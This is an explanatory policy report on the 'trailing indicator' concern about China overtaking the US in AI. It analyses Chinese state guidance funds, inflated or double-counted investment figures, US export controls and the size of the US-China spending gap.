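# China's AI investment and US AI policy: the "trailing indicator" concern

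## What is the "trailing indicator" concern about China and AI?

The "trailing indicator" concern is that the United States will learn too late that China has overtaken it in artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese state has made AI a national priority and invests heavily in it, but such investment takes years to show results. Many American officials and companies conclude that Washington should respond to the investment now, before China leads on any measure of performance. Critics think the danger is overstated. They object most to loosening safeguards, a policy often proposed alongside the warning. Safeguards include testing, incident reporting, limits on release and similar practices that developers and governments use to try to keep AI systems from causing harm.

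A trailing indicator is a measure that shows a change only after the change has happened. Unemployment is a standard example. When a recession starts, firms first cut overtime and stop hiring, and they lay people off only if orders stay low. When it ends, they wait until they are sure of the recovery before they hire again. The US recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, but unemployment kept rising until that October. Anyone who looked only at the unemployment rate would have thought the economy was still shrinking months after it had begun to grow.

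### Two meanings of the phrase

In the argument over China the phrase has no clear author, and it can carry two quite different meanings.

The first is about the timing of policy. A government that pays for chip plants, power stations and laboratories today gets better AI models from them some years later, and those models take more time to show up in test scores, export sales or weapons. If the American government waited for those signs, it would then need years more to pass laws, train people and build, and a lead lost by then may be very hard to win back. In Senate testimony for the American AI company Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) applied this reasoning to the recent past, saying that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to keep and extend the American lead, and adding, "We must not repeat that mistake."

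If test scores are discounted because they trail, good American scores can't count as evidence against the warning. Other evidence is needed to judge whether the warning is right, and China's spending alone doesn't show that it will lead.

The phrase's other meaning is an objection to that step. Spending totals themselves reflect earlier decisions by ministries, funds and companies, sometimes about a kind of AI that has since gone out of fashion, so they are a poor guide to what a country's laboratories can do now.

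China's own record gives some support to this. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese startups' share of the world's equity funding for AI jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, well above the American 38 percent. Yet when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later, it was clear that Chinese developers had fallen behind. Chinese leaders had thought of AI mostly as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. Chinese firms had done very well at some of these, but the next major advance was in a different area. In early 2025 the reverse happened. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year before, while the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was astonishing observers with its R1 model. Venture capital is only part of the money, however, and state-owned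 enterprises and local governments were meanwhile rushing to use DeepSeek's models despite their debts.

DeepSeek's history helps to explain the lag. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the laboratory back to its parent company, a hedge fund called High-Flyer. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. It wanted them for trading shares, but they also gave it compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the world noticed the consequences two and a half years later. American policy lagged too, and the study attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the "lagging impact" of the first American restrictions on chip sales, which for a year left Nvidia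 free to sell China slightly slowed versions of its best products.

Money still matters, since High-Flyer's chips were an investment, but a national total, whether large or small, is weak evidence about whether a lead is coming. The two meanings are compatible. If proof of a Chinese lead would come late and spending is a poor forecast of it, officials who want early warning need other measures, such as how much compute is running, how good the newest models are and how many firms use them.

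### How China became a reason for American AI policy

Much of the American alarm goes back to a goal that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published in July 2017 in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set itself three deadlines.

| Year | Goal | Size of core AI industry | Size of related industries |
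|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was roughly $150 billion at the time. The targets are for the size of the industry and don't specify how much the state would invest. In the same document, the council listed what China lacked, including original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and admitted that the supply of top researchers fell far short of demand. So the government thought China was behind when it set the 2030 goal. According to Singer and Sheehan, the plan's financing was not what made it new. Beijing had been running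 state venture funds since 2005 and now directed them to AI, while provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs with research parks and subsidies.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. The commission approved its final report in March 2021. Its best-known warning, which appears in Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), was that China has "the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" as the leader in AI within a decade if current trends continue. This is already the trailing indicator argument, since the commission believed America was ahead but called for action because of the trend. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell cloud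 computing.

The commission called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment", VentureBeat reported. NSCAI's *The Final Report*, published in 2021, also urged the country to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips. The commission was alarmed about China but also wanted more safeguards, and it gave whole chapters to testing AI systems and to protecting privacy and civil liberties. It wrote that the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology, a passage highlighted in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

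In October 2022, the Biden administration turned to new export controls, which are legal limits on selling a technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, set them out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They covered advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. Bureau officials gave military modernisation and surveillance as reasons for the controls, and one of them also cited the State Council's 2017 goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.

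The aim had also grown. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, and the bureau told the public that the rules reflected this approach, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). This is more demanding than a two-generation lead because there is no fixed target after which the government can relax, and the government can pursue it without evidence that its rival is close.

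DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Ball (2025) described it in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* as the first model to publicly match the performance of o1, OpenAI's best "reasoning" model. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January the Nasdaq fell by more than 3 percent, as Brookings noted, and Nvidia lost over $600 billion in market value.

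Part of the shock was DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $5.6 million, which was tiny next to American budgets. According to CSIS, that figure is for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, and assumes 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as well as the chips themselves. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone. Analysts also disagreed about how close DeepSeek had come to the best American models. Singer and Sheehan put R1 squarely among the frontier models, the most capable of its time. CSIS compared DeepSeek's work with the best American models of mid-2024, which would put it some months behind.

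Politicians and investors reacted to R1 without waiting for these distinctions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957. Within days, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeated the comparison on the Senate floor (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Trump spoke of "a wake-up call for our industries". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that R1 proved Trump right to have rescinded Biden's rules on AI safety, which in Sacks's view had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*.

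The worry was bipartisan. At a hearing of the U.S. Congress (2025) that June, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Krishnamoorthi used the term to mean AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. The remark followed a clip from *The Matrix*, in which humans fight a machine army that has escaped their control, and the speech expressed fear of the technology itself as well as of China.

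A month later, competition became the organising idea of federal AI policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is headed "Winning the Race", and its introduction opens with the claim that America is racing for "global dominance" in the technology. This is race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country will win. China is not named in the introduction but is named in later headings, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summed up the goal as supremacy in the race with China.

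The White House based a long list of policies on the race. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider withholding AI money from states whose own AI laws might make that money less effective. The list also included faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of the chip controls. Its safeguards included research into how models work internally and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The officials behind the list believed America was ahead, and described it in the online summary of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* as the current world leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models.

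US officials still express both confidence and alarm about China's progress in AI. In June 2026, a Brookings podcast played clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In April, Futurism correspondent Wilkins had quoted a Stanford University summary in which China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". Liu and Widder ask how real the race is at a time when Trump and Xi Jinping are holding talks on AI.

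### Four questions in one

Bessent and Stanford can both be right if they are talking about different things. Another Brookings analysis argues that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the pursuit of AGI mattered, but that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. "Is China ahead?" is too coarse a question. The trailing-indicator concern combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

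Whether China is investing on the scale that Americans fear depends on what one counts. State investment, which comes from governments and state-owned bodies, is distinct from private investment, and the amount officials have promised can differ from the amount spent.

Judging whether China is catching up requires looking at models, chips and users as well as budgets, because funding and ability diverged widely in 2022 and again in 2025.

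If China gained a lead of a few months in frontier models, that lead might matter a great deal to an army but hardly at all to an economy. Economic gains depend more on diffusion, the spread of a technology until most firms use it.

The last question, and the easiest to overlook, is whether the proposed policies would help. People who share the alarm about China want different policies. Sacks saw DeepSeek as a reason to be glad that Biden's safety rules were gone. Chhabra told the Senate that advanced chips, and the tools to make them, were the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Sacks wants fewer rules for American AI developers, while Chhabra wants limits on what American chip companies may sell. The size of China's investment does not show which of them is right.

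## How much does the Chinese state invest in AI?

The most detailed count of Chinese government funds found that they had put about $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of just under $8 billion a year. Bank of America forecast up to $56 billion of government spending on AI in 2025 alone, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). Larger figures, some above $1 trillion, cover every industry the state favours and include a lot of money that investors have only promised.

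Most of these numbers concern government guidance funds, investment funds that the state sets up to draw other capital into its chosen industries. These funds buy shares rather than give grants, so the state may make a profit or lose everything it put in, and the sum invested is a poor guide to the final cost to taxpayers.

### How the money reaches a company

The national venture capital guidance fund is a recent example. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and the Ministry of Finance launched it on 26 December 2025. Its rules appear in Ouyang (2025), *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*, and the money moves in four steps:

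1. The central government puts 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) into a national fund company.
2. The national company puts money into three regional funds, which cover the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Local governments, state-owned companies, banks and private investors can add their own.
3. The regional funds put money into sub-funds, of which they plan more than 600. No regional fund may be the largest investor in a sub-fund.
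4. The sub-funds, which private venture capitalists typically run, buy shares in companies. At least 70 percent of their money must go to young firms.

Investment firms manage the middle layer. Shenzhen Capital Group, for instance, runs the Greater Bay Area fund, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025).

Older guidance funds work in much the same way, which makes their money hard to follow. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) matched 1,863 government funds with China's company registry and found that 73 percent of the money went into other funds first. The researchers had to trace four layers of ownership to link more than 90 percent of it to companies that produce goods or services.

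Investors attach conditions to the money as it passes down to companies. Wang describes these conditions in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, drawing on interviews with Chinese investors and start-up employees. Local officials often demand that a company reinvest in the local economy, for example by opening a factory there. They change posts every three to five years and want results they can show before their next review. Private fund managers protect themselves against failure with buy-back clauses. If a company misses a revenue target or hasn't listed on a stock exchange by an agreed date, it must buy back the investor's shares with interest. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals have such a clause, and the founder is personally liable in roughly two-thirds of cases. Funds have pursued founders' own assets and put founders who can't pay on a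 national blacklist of debtors.

Chinese leaders call state investment "patient capital", and the national funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years. But Wang argues that the investors who pass this money on to companies often want it back within three to five years. If China's advantage is that the state can wait longer than private investors, these shorter deadlines partly reduce it.

The cabinet has tried to fix this. The *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) encouraged local governments to lower or drop their reinvestment quotas, told them not to set up funds to lure companies, and warned against stacking too many layers of funds. It also barred them from forcing state-owned companies and banks to contribute, which suggests that some had been doing so.

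### Why the state became the main investor

In 2018, deals with foreign investors made up 54.8 percent of the value of Chinese venture capital. Wang reports that their share had fallen to about 20 percent by 2023. Tension between the US and Chinese governments drove much of the decline. President Biden's order of August 2023 restricted American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. It took effect only in January 2025, but many firms had left China or split off their Chinese branches by then.

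Private Chinese investors could not replace them. New financial rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had supplied most domestic private money. In 2021 regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan and opened a campaign against other internet companies. The ride-hailing company DiDi had to leave the New York Stock Exchange, and other Chinese companies risked removal from American exchanges under a US auditing law. Venture investors make most of their profit when a company lists its shares, so fewer listings gave them less reason to invest.

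In 2014 Beijing cracked down on the tax breaks and cheap land that local governments had used to attract companies, and many of them set up investment funds as a substitute. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the boom in government venture investment to a reform of China's budget law, and finds that this investment began to grow rapidly in 2014 and gradually outpaced private investment. So American policy sped up a change that was already under way.

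Estimates of the state's share of investment depend on what is counted as state money. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* quotes an investment banker who said that state-backed investors' share of the money in yuan funds rose from 20 percent to 41 percent between 2014 and 2023. Yang (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金*, puts the state's share of new commitments in the first half of 2024 at more than 80 percent, but this counts money from companies the state only partly owns. For 2024 as a whole, the Chinese news site Laoyaoba reports that the state's share of the money from institutional investors was 88.8 percent. The state's share grew partly because other investors pulled back. Institutions committed 1.27 trillion yuan in 2024, about 60 percent of the 2020 level. Guidance funds, however, increased their contributions by 44 percent from the year before, to 229.9 billion yuan.

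*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, July 2026) describes the state as the country's leading technology investor. Even DeepSeek, which grew with a hedge fund's money, now has state-backed shareholders. It raised nearly $16 billion in a single round from investors including private technology companies and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Only part of that sum is state investment.

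### What the big numbers count

Two of the most quoted numbers go back to one Chinese data company, Zero2IPO, and two others to Beraja and colleagues.

| Figure | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 12.19 trillion yuan | Zero2IPO, in Yang | Target size of all guidance funds, end of 2023 |
| 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) | Zero2IPO, in Wang | Capital committed to all guidance funds, end of 2024 |
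| About 4.5 trillion yuan | He Jie, a member of China's top political advisory body, in Yang | Money that government funds managed, mid-2024 |
| $912 billion | Beraja and colleagues | Total capital of 1,863 government funds, mid-2023 |
| $184 billion | Beraja and colleagues | Government funds' investments in AI firms, 2000–2023 |
| Up to $56 billion | Bank of America, in Tech Wire Asia | Forecast of government capital expenditure on AI, 2025 |

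The 7.7 trillion yuan is committed capital, which investors have promised to a fund but may not have paid in. Zero2IPO calculated it by adding up the registered capital of 2,178 funds. Excluding partnerships with private companies to build infrastructure leaves 2,023 funds with 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62 percent of their combined fundraising target of 10.39 trillion. Both totals cover every industry that the state favours, not only AI.

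Most people estimate AI's share from the work of Beraja and colleagues, who reported that nearly a quarter of government fund investment went to AI firms. They identified these firms by searching the business descriptions of 80 million registered companies for keywords. The keywords include "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". A company that installs conveyor belts could be counted as an AI firm if it lists automation among its activities. The search could also miss a chipmaker whose registration mentions none of the keywords, so the total may leave out some AI investment as well as include some that isn't AI.

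Government funds had invested in 9,623 of the 1.4 million AI firms the search found. Stanford SCCEI's later summary, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, instead describes all 1.4 million as recipients.

There is also some doubt about the total, because Beraja and colleagues call the $912 billion the funds' capital in one passage and the amount they invested in another. The two can differ widely, since a fund may hold money for years before it buys anything. They put AI's share at 23 percent, but 23 percent of $912 billion is $210 billion, not $184 billion. The percentage probably refers to a smaller total, perhaps the money they could trace to companies.

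Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, brought the $184 billion figure to a much wider public. Stanford HAI used it to make the fair point that comparisons of private investment alone understate how much capital goes into Chinese AI. But the figure covers 24 years and is easy to mistake for a current budget. It averages $7.7 billion a year. That average understates recent years because the funds' AI investments have grown steadily since 2015. Even if the funds had invested the entire sum in the nine years from 2015 to 2023, the average would be only about $20 billion a year.

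As a rough check, if AI firms received 23 percent of the 229.9 billion yuan that guidance funds contributed in 2024, they got about 53 billion yuan ($7 billion). This estimate excludes money from other state investors in the same funds, and AI's share may have risen since 2023.

Bank of America's $56 billion is about seven times the long-run average because it is a different measure, a forecast of capital expenditure. This means spending on lasting assets, and in China much of it goes into data centres and their power supply. The bank forecast in June 2025 that the government would spend up to 400 billion yuan that year. China's whole budget for science and technology in 2025 was 1.24 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. It would be remarkable for AI alone to take a third of that, so the bank probably included money from outside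 the science budget.

The bank may have left some state investment out of its government figure. It listed telecom operators and special-purpose bonds separately, but the state controls the big operators and local governments issue the bonds. If both count as state money, state investment could reach about $74 billion, at the top of the bank's range.

Government funds have probably been buying $7 billion to $20 billion of shares in AI companies a year recently, based on a traceable dataset. Data centres and power equipment may bring the state's total annual spending to $50 billion or more, but that figure depends on one bank's forecast.

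### The three national funds

The largest of the central government's own funds is for chips. Its official name is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, but it is better known as the Big Fund. It has had three phases:

| Phase | Year | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) |
| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |

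The Big Fund's phases together come to nearly $100 billion. The first phase helped build up the chipmaker SMIC, the memory company YMTC and suppliers of chipmaking machines. AI developers need such companies, but so do makers of phones, cars and washing machines, so it would be wrong to count the whole Big Fund as AI investment.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund followed in January 2025, with 60.06 billion yuan. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the third phase of the Big Fund supplied 60 billion yuan of this and is the only outside investor. Adding 344 billion and 60 billion yuan therefore counts the same money twice, although news reports make the new fund look like an addition to the Big Fund. The fund has 13 years to invest, which works out at about $630 million a year.

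It is hard to say what the fund has bought so far. On 19 October 2026 an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told a press conference that the fund had already invested in a number of high-quality projects, but did not name them or give amounts, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

The last is the venture fund whose money the four steps above follow. Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) reports that the fund has 100 billion yuan of its own capital and aims to mobilise a trillion. The trillion-yuan figure became well known first. In March 2025, nine months before the launch, the NDRC said it expected the fund to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and the private sector over 20 years. The International Federation of Robotics reported this expected money as state investment,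 under the headline *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025), and Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 likewise lists a "$138 billion state VC fund".

The hoped-for total looks ambitious. The rules limit the average sub-fund to 1 billion yuan, so 600 of them would hold at most 600 billion yuan. The rest would have to come from further sub-funds, direct deals or investors who co-invest in individual companies. The money will also be split between AI and other fields, including quantum technology, biomedicine and aerospace.

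Official statements aren't always clear even on simpler matters, such as the size of the three regional funds. Ouyang reported that the funds should exceed 50 billion yuan in total, while China Daily wrote two days later that they were worth more than 50 billion each. Wang gives registered sizes of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each, which fits China Daily's version better.

Together, these errors more than triple the total. Adding 344 billion yuan for chips, 60 billion for AI and a trillion for the venture fund gives about 1.4 trillion yuan, or $195 billion. Without the double counting and the money that is only hoped for, the sum is 444 billion yuan, or about $61 billion. All of that is capital committed for use over many years, and much of it will go to things other than AI.

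Chinese officials say that guidance funds attract "social capital", a term that covers any money from outside government budgets, whether it comes from private investors, state-owned companies or state-run banks. When a fund reports that it has raised several times its own capital in this way, much of the money may have come from other arms of the state.

### What the totals leave out

The Chinese state also funds technology through channels other than guidance funds, some of them large. China Daily's *Funding the tech future* (2026) reports that the central bank's programme for technology lending has grown to 800 billion yuan. Under the programme, the central bank lends to commercial banks at 1.75 percent for three to five years, and those banks lend to technology companies. China Banking News reports that banks had 3.27 trillion yuan in outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology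 firms at the end of 2024, 21.2 percent more than a year earlier.

These sums don't belong in the fund totals because borrowers have to repay them. The state's subsidy is the discount on the interest rate. If banks would otherwise have paid a hypothetical 3 percent, using the whole 800 billion yuan would save them 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) a year across all of technology.

In early 2025 Beijing's city government announced a 15-year, 100 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, and Shenzhen planned one of 10 billion yuan. A complete count of guidance funds would include these once they exist, but not the tax breaks and other subsidies that local governments pay for from their ordinary budgets.

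The state also buys AI and pays for research. Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year, and cite an estimate that the government spent up to $10 billion on AI research and development in 2018. Each figure is at least nearly as large as the funds' average yearly investment. The fund totals also exclude cheap electricity for data centres and military spending on AI, since neither involves buying shares in a company. Military spending may be the most important omission for someone worried about security.

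Targets, double counting and loose definitions inflate the published fund totals, but those totals also leave out loans, purchases and subsidies.

### Waste, and the electric-car precedent

A total also counts money spent on an empty building the same as money spent on a useful laboratory, and China has paid for some of both. After ChatGPT appeared, cities and companies rushed into AI, and developers proposed more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024. National planners had wanted data centres in the western provinces, where power is cheaper, but many of the proposals were for sites elsewhere. Wang reports that many centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

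By mid-2023 China also had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called this "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in two years.

Government signals explain much of the crowding. When Beijing names a priority, provinces adjust their funds to match and private investors follow. In November 2023 the industry ministry named humanoid robots as a technology of the future, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Unitree, a robot maker, had raised only modest sums for several years, but after the announcement it took in nearly 1 billion yuan from state-backed and private investors. It has since sought a stock market value of 42 billion yuan.

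Chinese critics have complained for some time that guidance funds distort investment, and according to Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025), these complaints pushed the country's top policymakers to step in. He Jie, the political adviser, said the funds overlapped heavily and drew in too little outside money. The Big Fund has also had failed projects and corruption scandals, according to Fortune (2024). In the 2025 guidelines, the State Council's office told governments not to set up duplicate funds for the same industry and to guard against overcapacity. According to Wang, many observers doubt Beijing will enforce such rules, because the oversupply helps spread AI through the economy.

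The electric-car industry illustrates the case for the Chinese method. Between 2015 and 2019, state subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licences helped create about 500 electric-car ventures. Roughly 400 of them closed after 2020, when subsidies shrank and competition grew. The survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply. One of them, BYD, sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars in 2025, compared with Tesla's 1.64 million, and became the world's largest maker of such cars. The government used state capital to build up the solar industry in a similar way. Investors lost a great deal of money in these industries, but China gained strong exporters.

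Wang thinks AI may follow the same pattern. The glut of models cut the price of using them by more than 90 percent, and use on China's public clouds was nearly five times as high in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. Chinese AI companies are now looking for customers abroad. On this view, wasted investment is an unavoidable part of a fast and brutal selection, and Americans who take comfort from idle data centres are repeating a mistake that carmakers made.

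The comparison with electric cars is imperfect. Electric-car makers could buy or make nearly everything they needed, whereas American export controls keep Chinese AI developers from getting the best chips, and more money doesn't easily solve that. An idle data centre also loses value as its chips age. DeepSeek became well known before the big state investors arrived.

Beraja and colleagues counted the software products that AI firms had registered before and after an investment. At the time of the deal, privately backed firms had produced three times as much software as government-backed ones, so government funds may have been choosing weaker companies. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their output by around 500 percent, faster than the privately backed ones. Private investors also seemed to value the state's choices. Of the firms that had both kinds of backing,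 71 percent got the government's money first.

This counts against the idea that officials simply throw money away. But it is easier to grow fast from a low base, and the privately backed firms still produced more software in total. A count of products also doesn't measure their quality. The study can't show what these companies would have done without the state, and the economists wrote that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the investment.

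China's electric car industry shows why timing matters to the trailing-indicator concern. Around 2020, hundreds of its companies were failing and a lot of money had been lost. Five years later, the industry led the world. Waste in Chinese AI therefore doesn't prove that the investment is failing.

### How American restrictions spur Chinese spending

China set up its AI fund within days of new American restrictions. In January 2025 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and added more Chinese companies to its trade blacklist, as Verdict noted. Chinese authorities approved the fund on 17 January, according to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*. Wang takes this as a sign that American attempts to hold back China's AI industry have accelerated Chinese government spending.

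At most, the January controls sped up a decision to move chip money into AI, though the timing is suggestive. Officials could hardly have designed a 60 billion yuan fund in a few days, and the money was already in the third phase of the Big Fund, which dates from May 2024.

The longer record is better evidence that Chinese state investment responds to US controls. Beijing began funding a domestic chip industry in 2014, eight years before the Biden administration's first broad controls, so it didn't need American pressure to start. But the third phase of its state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, was the first after those controls and was slightly larger than the previous two combined. Fortune suggested that American efforts could be one reason, along with the recent successes of Chinese chip companies. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reports that Chinese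 chip companies formed a smaller fund, of 3.91 billion yuan, in June 2026 as American export curbs tightened.

Restrictions on investment have had a similar effect. When American investors withdrew, Chinese companies lost funding, advice and contacts, and the state replaced the funding. Wang doubts that blocking more American investment would change much, because Chinese AI companies aren't short of money.

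Some of the Chinese spending that American officials cite as a reason for tougher controls exists because of earlier controls, which makes it harder to treat that spending as an alarm. If officials answer each new fund with further restrictions, they should expect more funds. This doesn't show that the controls are a mistake, since China has to spend billions to copy chips it used to buy and may still end up with worse ones.

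## Do the spending figures show the United States falling behind?

No, the United States outspends China on AI by a wide margin, and the margin in private investment nearly doubled in 2025. The Chinese state probably steers more money into AI companies than the US government does, but that sum is small next to what American technology companies spend. The best American models are ahead of China's by a much narrower margin, about seven months on one estimate, so the higher spending hasn't given the United States a comfortable lead.

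### The two countries side by side

State money, private investment and capital expenditure overlap, so a fair comparison looks at each separately. Adding them together would count some dollars twice. For example, OpenAI raises money from investors and uses much of it to rent data centres, whose owners report the building costs as capital expenditure.

For private investment the usual source is Stanford HAI, whose data supplier counts venture capital and similar deals in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Stanford HAI also searched federal records for AI grants and contracts. A rough Chinese counterpart to that search is in Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), though the security company's analysts had low confidence in their figure for the central government. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026),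 from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, has recent figures for Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies. Fortune reported the American companies' plans in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*

| Kind of money | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government research and purchasing | $5.9 billion (2024) | Several billion dollars a year (2025 estimate) | US: federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements (Stanford HAI). China: central government AI research (Recorded Future) |
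| State-led investment funds | No close counterpart | About $16 billion a year (2025 estimate) | Guidance funds' investments in AI companies, broadly defined, including some private money (Recorded Future) |
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Deals in AI companies (Stanford HAI) |
| Private investment, 2013–2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | The same |
| Capital expenditure of large companies | Plans for 2026: Amazon about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion | Alibaba: about $18 billion (year to March 2026). Tencent: about $7.6 billion (second quarter of 2026) | All capital spending, including some unrelated to AI (Fortune; BOFIT, at 7 yuan to the dollar) |

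The gap is widest in private investment, where the US total in 2025 was 23 times China's. US investment grew by 160 percent that year and Chinese investment by 32 percent, so the ratio in 2024 was about 12 to 1. Over the period since 2013, it was just under 6 to 1. Most of the recent difference comes from generative AI, which produces text, images and code. US companies in that field raised $163.6 billion in 2025, and Chinese companies raised $1.5 billion.

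These figures make China look weaker than it is because they leave out guidance funds and count only investment deals. Alibaba can pay for its Qwen models out of its own revenue, and a hedge fund's profits funded DeepSeek, but neither kind of funding is recorded as a deal. The figures also miss Google's spending on its own models, so it makes sense to look at capital expenditure as well.

The four American companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026. In April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that the total was $650 billion. The difference of up to $90 billion is larger than the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years. But Alibaba and Tencent aren't the only Chinese companies building data centres. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the state telecom operators build them too. A better comparison is the research firm Rhodium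 Group's estimate, cited by BOFIT, that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025.

Chinese state spending can't close a gap of this size. Even on the highest reading, Bank of America's forecast of that spending for 2025 was about $74 billion, and Amazon alone plans to spend about three times that in 2026.

Whether the United States is behind in government spending depends on what is counted. Recorded Future cites $11.2 billion in the 2025 federal budget for research on AI and information technology together. Its analysts also cite $2.8 billion for civilian research on AI and closely related work alone, and think Chinese central government spending is roughly similar to this narrower figure. China spends more if guidance funds are included, but those funds may get their money back, unlike agencies that award research grants.

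Dollar comparisons also don't account for differences in price. Engineers, buildings and electricity generally cost less in China, so a billion dollars buys more of them there. But chips are the largest cost of an AI data centre, and if buyers in China can't get the best ones, the same money buys less computing.

### Alexandr Wang's claim to Congress

Many Americans have nonetheless heard that China spends three times as much on AI as the United States. The claim spread largely through Alexandr Wang (not the Wang who studied China's guidance funds), then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells training data and AI services to companies and the Pentagon.

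On 18 July 2023 he told a House subcommittee that China was "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024). Later in the same statement he dropped the word "government" and said that "the U.S. is still spending three times less than China". TIME repeated the broader version, reporting that China was spending three times more than the US on developing AI tools.

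In a written statement for a Senate forum that December, Alexandr Wang (2023) said China's government was on track to spend $14.75 billion on AI in 2023, while President Biden had requested $5.5 billion for the 2024 fiscal year. The Chinese figure is about 2.7 times the American one.

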